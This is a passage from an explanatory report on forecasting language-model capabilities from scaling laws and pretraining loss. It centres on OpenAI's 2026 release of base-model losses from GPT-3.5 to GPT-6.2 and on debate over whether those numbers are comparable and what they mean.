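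Skills that small models don't yet show are harder to predict. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on different amounts of task data. They described performance as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a certain point and rising after that. They fitted an "emergence law" for how this point moves with the amount of fine-tuning data, then extended it to almost no data to estimate when a model would manage the task from a few examples in its prompt.

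In a hypothetical example, models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples begin to improve at a task once their loss falls to 2.6. With 1,000 examples, they begin to improve at 2.4, and with 100, at 2.2. If the pattern continues, a model that sees only ten examples in its prompt should begin to improve at about 2.0. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.1 would then expect the skill to appear soon, even though none of its models shows any sign of it without fine-tuning.

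This is the most direct attempt to solve the problem that Du and colleagues' threshold could not be located from scores above it. But the method needs a collection of examples, so someone must already have thought of the skill and be able to describe it. It also assumes that the threshold keeps moving in the same way when the examples run out.

#### Learning from other people's training runs

A developer can also use existing models, which saves the cost of training a special series. In their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto looked for patterns across public models. Lourie and colleagues describe the method as replacing scale with hidden variables inferred from the data, an idea similar to the capability scale in the Rosetta Stone paper. But the method mixes models trained on different text, and those differences can change how loss relates to skill.

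Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast a model's later test scores. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tests. Its inputs are the model's scores so far, the compute used between them, and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens.

Given the first 20% of a new run, the network forecast the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. An S-shaped law based on average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss. The network also gave a range for each forecast that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time. Without retraining, it worked on models much larger than those it was trained on, and on one that isn't a pure transformer.

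About 90% of the improvement over the S-shaped law came from using the history of scores and dropping the fixed formula. The other 10% came from the token probabilities, which is direct evidence that average loss discards useful information about skills. Here, though, that information improved predictions much less than the scores did.

The small average error makes the task look easier than it was, although some scores were easy to predict. On MMLU, where small models barely improve, always guessing the average score from the training runs would have given an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped law. More importantly, Hu and colleagues forecast the rest of a run that had already started. This can help a developer decide whether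 to stop early, but the developer has to pay for a fifth of the large run first.

### Comparing models by loss when the text stays the same

A developer can make some decisions without forecasting a score. If two designs trained on the same text always have the same skills at the same loss, the better design is the one that reaches each loss with less compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that loss and skills corresponded in this way when the models' size, settings, design or even tokenizer changed, as long as the training text stayed fixed.

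Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a method on this finding in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They compared transformers that apply normalisation before each block with transformers that apply it after. On several easy tests, both kinds followed the same curve of accuracy against loss. But the Stanford experiments found differences in skill at nearly equal loss, so the match between loss and skill is probably close but not exact.

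The rule doesn't specify which skills come with a given loss. It also can't help developers choose training text, because the correspondence no longer holds when the text changes. To choose text, they can compare the test scores of small models directly, as in the contest on filtering web pages.

Even comparisons of loss need far more care with small models than researchers usually take. The loss a model reaches depends on its hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. In the 2026 experiments, trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size did not reveal a scaling law. Trying 64 revealed one, and trying 256 made it accurate. Good combinations were rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include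 at least one such combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger.

With this much tuning, laws fitted to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters gave good forecasts at 268 million, but they became unreliable at much larger sizes. Laws fitted to separate samples of runs agreed closely near the data but gave very different floors (the loss at which the curve levels off), and a long extrapolation eventually depends on the floor. In the comparison of transformers, normalisation before the block was better at the sizes tested. The fitted curves predicted that the other design would eventually overtake it if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. The 2026 paper's conclusion therefore rests on the results near the data and on the winning design being easier to tune.

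### Which forecasts to rely on

The next table compares the forecasts that have published errors. The middle column compares the target's compute with that of all the runs used to make the forecast. Relative errors and percentage points are different units, so the last column gives only a rough comparison.

| What the researchers forecast | How much more compute the target used | Error |
|---|---|---|
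| Average of 17 tests | 21 times | 0.05 to 2.94%, relative |
| The same average, without the largest small model | 240 times | 10.64%, relative |
| Four single tests, from average loss | 21 times | 2 to 82%, relative |
| Eight single tests, from task loss | 31 and 75 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| 66 single tests, from the start of the same run | 5 times | 1.99 points |

Forecasting an average score across several tests is the safest choice if small models already do better than chance on those tests, but it is also the least informative. An average over common-sense and science questions is little help to someone who needs to know whether the next model will be able to break into computer systems. Scores on single tests are predictable often enough to be worth trying to forecast, but a developer has to check whether each test is predictable, using its own small models and a fixed way of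 asking the questions.

The reliability of all these forecasts depends on how far they extrapolate. Forecasts of scores are well supported when the target model uses tens of times more compute than the experiments, but much less so beyond a few hundred times. The main exception is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute. Because it covered only selected coding problems under one company's carefully controlled conditions, it is weak evidence that such long forecasts usually work, though good evidence that they are possible.

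Predictions are weakest for new skills. OpenAI excluded problems that small models never solved, Gadre and colleagues dropped tests with scores near chance, and Bhagia and colleagues avoided a question format that small models can't handle. These choices were sensible, but they mean that the successful predictions mostly concern skills already visible in small models. Fine-tuning may give early warning of a new skill, but neither it nor the other methods can forecast a skill that nobody has thought to test.

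Nearly all of this work also concerns base models. A developer can forecast part of a reinforcement learning run from its early stages, as Khatri and colleagues did, but only for the tasks it has chosen and once the run is under way. Since post-training has produced some of the largest recent gains, even an accurate forecast of a base model's scores may be of little help in predicting what the product users receive can do.

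## OpenAI's loss record from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, figures that AI companies normally keep secret. In the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki argued that loss is the key to following progress in AI, and he linked particular abilities to particular levels of loss. If he is right, both claims about scaling look weaker, because post-training could not replace progress in pretraining for long and a falling loss would predict new skills.

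### What OpenAI measured

Each model had to predict the same text, a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that OpenAI had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI has relied on this kind of test for years. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes that model's developers as calling the internal codebase their best held-out text and joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

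*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the losses use the natural logarithm, so exp(−loss) gives the typical probability a model assigns to the right token. Most of the losses below come from Pachocki's post. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is approximate and comes from a statement by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that thezvi reproduced.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
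|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 44% | None named |
| Later models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI did not name | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

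GPT-6.2 Astra, the most recent released model in the series, came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An unreleased model has an even lower loss.

All these losses are far below 1.69, the floor in the Chinchilla formula, but that floor applies only to DeepMind's text and tokenizer.

Small differences in loss per token compound over a long text. The model with a loss of 0.76 improved on GPT-4 by 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens. It therefore gives a typical 100-token stretch of code about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times the probability that GPT-4 gave it. Some of that gain may come from predicting names and formatting better, so it doesn't measure how much better the model is at programming.

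### One number and many unforeseen abilities

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later methods mostly draw them out, so a better predictor gives those methods more to draw out. He also points out that ordinary tests stop being useful as models improve. GPT-4 had nearly mastered the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and researchers would learn little by giving GPT-2 a modern benchmark. Loss can still distinguish between models when one test is too easy and another is too hard.

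He also wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects more abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, was blunter in a comment that thezvi quotes, writing, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

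These statements are compatible because loss may rank OpenAI's base models correctly while the level at which a skill appears remains unknown until a model reaches it. Pachocki's position therefore agrees with the claim that a falling loss doesn't guarantee any particular skill.

His stronger suggestion, that lower loss brings major new abilities of some kind, is harder to judge. OpenAI matched the abilities to the losses afterwards and chose which abilities to list. As thezvi notes, almost everything about these models improved over time, so a correlation between loss and ability doesn't show that one caused the other. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is also hard to prove wrong, because nearly any impressive new skill would fulfil it.

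The mathematical results are Pachocki's best example. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the important results began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. This is stronger evidence than a list of abilities drawn up afterwards, because the company was already running the test. But the new model may also have differed in its post-training, and run-time compute mattered too. Thezvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of its "Pro-level" compute on each. A low loss may have been necessary for these results, but the base model did not produce them alone.

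### The years when loss hardly moved

The period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is the strongest evidence that capability can rise without much change in loss. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates of how long a human programmer would need to do the programming tasks that models could complete.

| Model | Length of task |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
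| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and task length grew eightfold. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, loss changed little and task length grew about 90-fold. These measurements are very noisy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. But an error of that size couldn't explain a 90-fold increase.

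Thezvi concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki concedes much of this. He says that one weakness of loss as a measure is that it omits advances outside pretraining, and that reasoning in written steps drastically raises capability without lowering the loss.

He can still reply that reasoning training needed a good base model. In his account, OpenAI developed it because GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively. If so, post-training was drawing out latent skills that the model had gained in pretraining, and it might eventually have run out of them. The flat years show that a developer can get very large gains from a base model of roughly fixed quality, but not that a much worse base model would have been good enough or that the gains could have continued indefinitely.

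Raschka is right that pretraining had not hit a plateau, even though the loss of most of OpenAI's new models hardly changed for almost three years. OpenAI had moved its effort to post-training smaller models, partly because chips were scarce. When it did train a much larger model, GPT-4.5, the loss fell to roughly the level that GPT-5.5 reached later, according to thezvi.

GPT-5 already outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, so GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-4.5, which has about the same loss, presumably comes largely from post-training. OpenAI could also test Pachocki's view directly by giving GPT-4.5's base model the same post-training as GPT-5.5. If loss is a good measure of latent ability, the two should then perform about equally well. If GPT-5.5 remained far ahead, the gap would have to come from something in its pretraining that loss doesn't capture. OpenAI has not published such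 a comparison.

### The steep fall in 2026

In a post for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's losses over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

The ratio of seven depends heavily on the choice to fit two lines. The fit has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) and at most 13 data points. The first line also combines two very different periods. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, as much as that line falls in more than three and a half years. The record is better described as a steep fall, a long flat stretch and another steep fall.

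That shape could arise without any sudden improvement in research. If a company delays larger pretraining runs for three years while it collects better methods and more chips, it will show several years of progress at once when it resumes. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 3.7 years before the post. A fall in loss of 0.15 over those 3.7 years averages 0.04 a year, about a quarter of the rate since February 2026.

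OpenAI gives a similar explanation. In a footnote, it attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two.

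The unknown floor makes the division even harder, because the same fall in loss takes much more effective compute when the loss is already close to the floor. The next table uses the exponents from the published Chinchilla formula and three invented floors for OpenAI's code.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss of GPT-4 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6 times |
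| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 270 times |

If better methods had tripled the effect of compute every year, they would have multiplied it about 58-fold between GPT-4's release and late 2026. That would be enough to explain the entire fall in loss in the first two rows without a larger training run, but not in the third. The exponents for OpenAI's models may differ from Chinchilla's, so these figures show only how much the result depends on the loss floor. OpenAI's losses alone are not enough to determine whether scale was necessary.

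The future pace is just as uncertain. At the 2026 rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months. At the earlier rate, the same fall would take roughly three years. Extrapolating from the 2026 rate is no safer than extrapolating from the earlier one was. Extending the earlier line from February 2026 would have given a fall of less than 0.02 over the next nine months, but the later line fell by about 0.12.

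Pachocki thinks the pace could rise further. He compares pretraining research with mathematics, where OpenAI's models suddenly began to answer open questions, and notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He conjectures that AI systems could find many of these insights as soon as 2027, though he acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. The conjecture fits the claim that better methods can substitute for larger training runs, since new algorithms would lower the loss even if compute stayed the same.

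### Whether the measurements are comparable

According to thezvi, Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible. Several features of the measurement could distort the curve.

OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the company corrected the losses for this. Suppose the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. The change could therefore have hidden some progress during the flat years. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

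Thezvi also notes that the company admits it has little held-out data. A small sample adds noise, but all the models were tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage would affect all of them. As a hypothetical example, if the sample contained 1,000 independent pieces of code, and the gap between two models' losses varied across them with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gap would have a standard error of about 0.016. That is roughly a tenth of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. Sampling noise could obscure small differences between neighbouring models, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

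A change in the training text is a more serious possibility. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because, it says, their training text makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general abilities. Later models could have a milder form of the same problem if the share of code kept changing. Losses on several kinds of text, such as law, biology and conversation, would show whether the improvement in 2026 was general.

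PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind raised a different objection, that a low loss doesn't prove accuracy. A model gets a low loss by predicting what people wrote, so if programmers often make a certain mistake, a good predictor gives that mistake a high probability where they tend to make it.

Comparisons between companies are even harder. They matter because Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, that none would cross until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Others who welcomed the data were less sure that loss is the right measure for such limits. One METR employee, in a personal comment that thezvi quotes, thought it was at least much better than training compute, because so much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would account for efficiency gains made in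 pretraining, which a limit on compute would miss.

Microsoft made the first direct comparison by testing its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same held-out code with OpenAI's permission. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, as IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* also reported. The two companies use the same tokenizer, which Suleyman said makes the numbers directly comparable. He called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested that other companies might need to use different test text and report bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer.

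Even this unusually clean comparison shows only that the two base models predict OpenAI's code about equally well. If Microsoft trained on a larger share of code, its model could match OpenAI's on this code and still be worse at other things. Giving both base models the same post-training and testing them on a wide range of tasks would show how well equal loss predicts equal ability when the training text differs.
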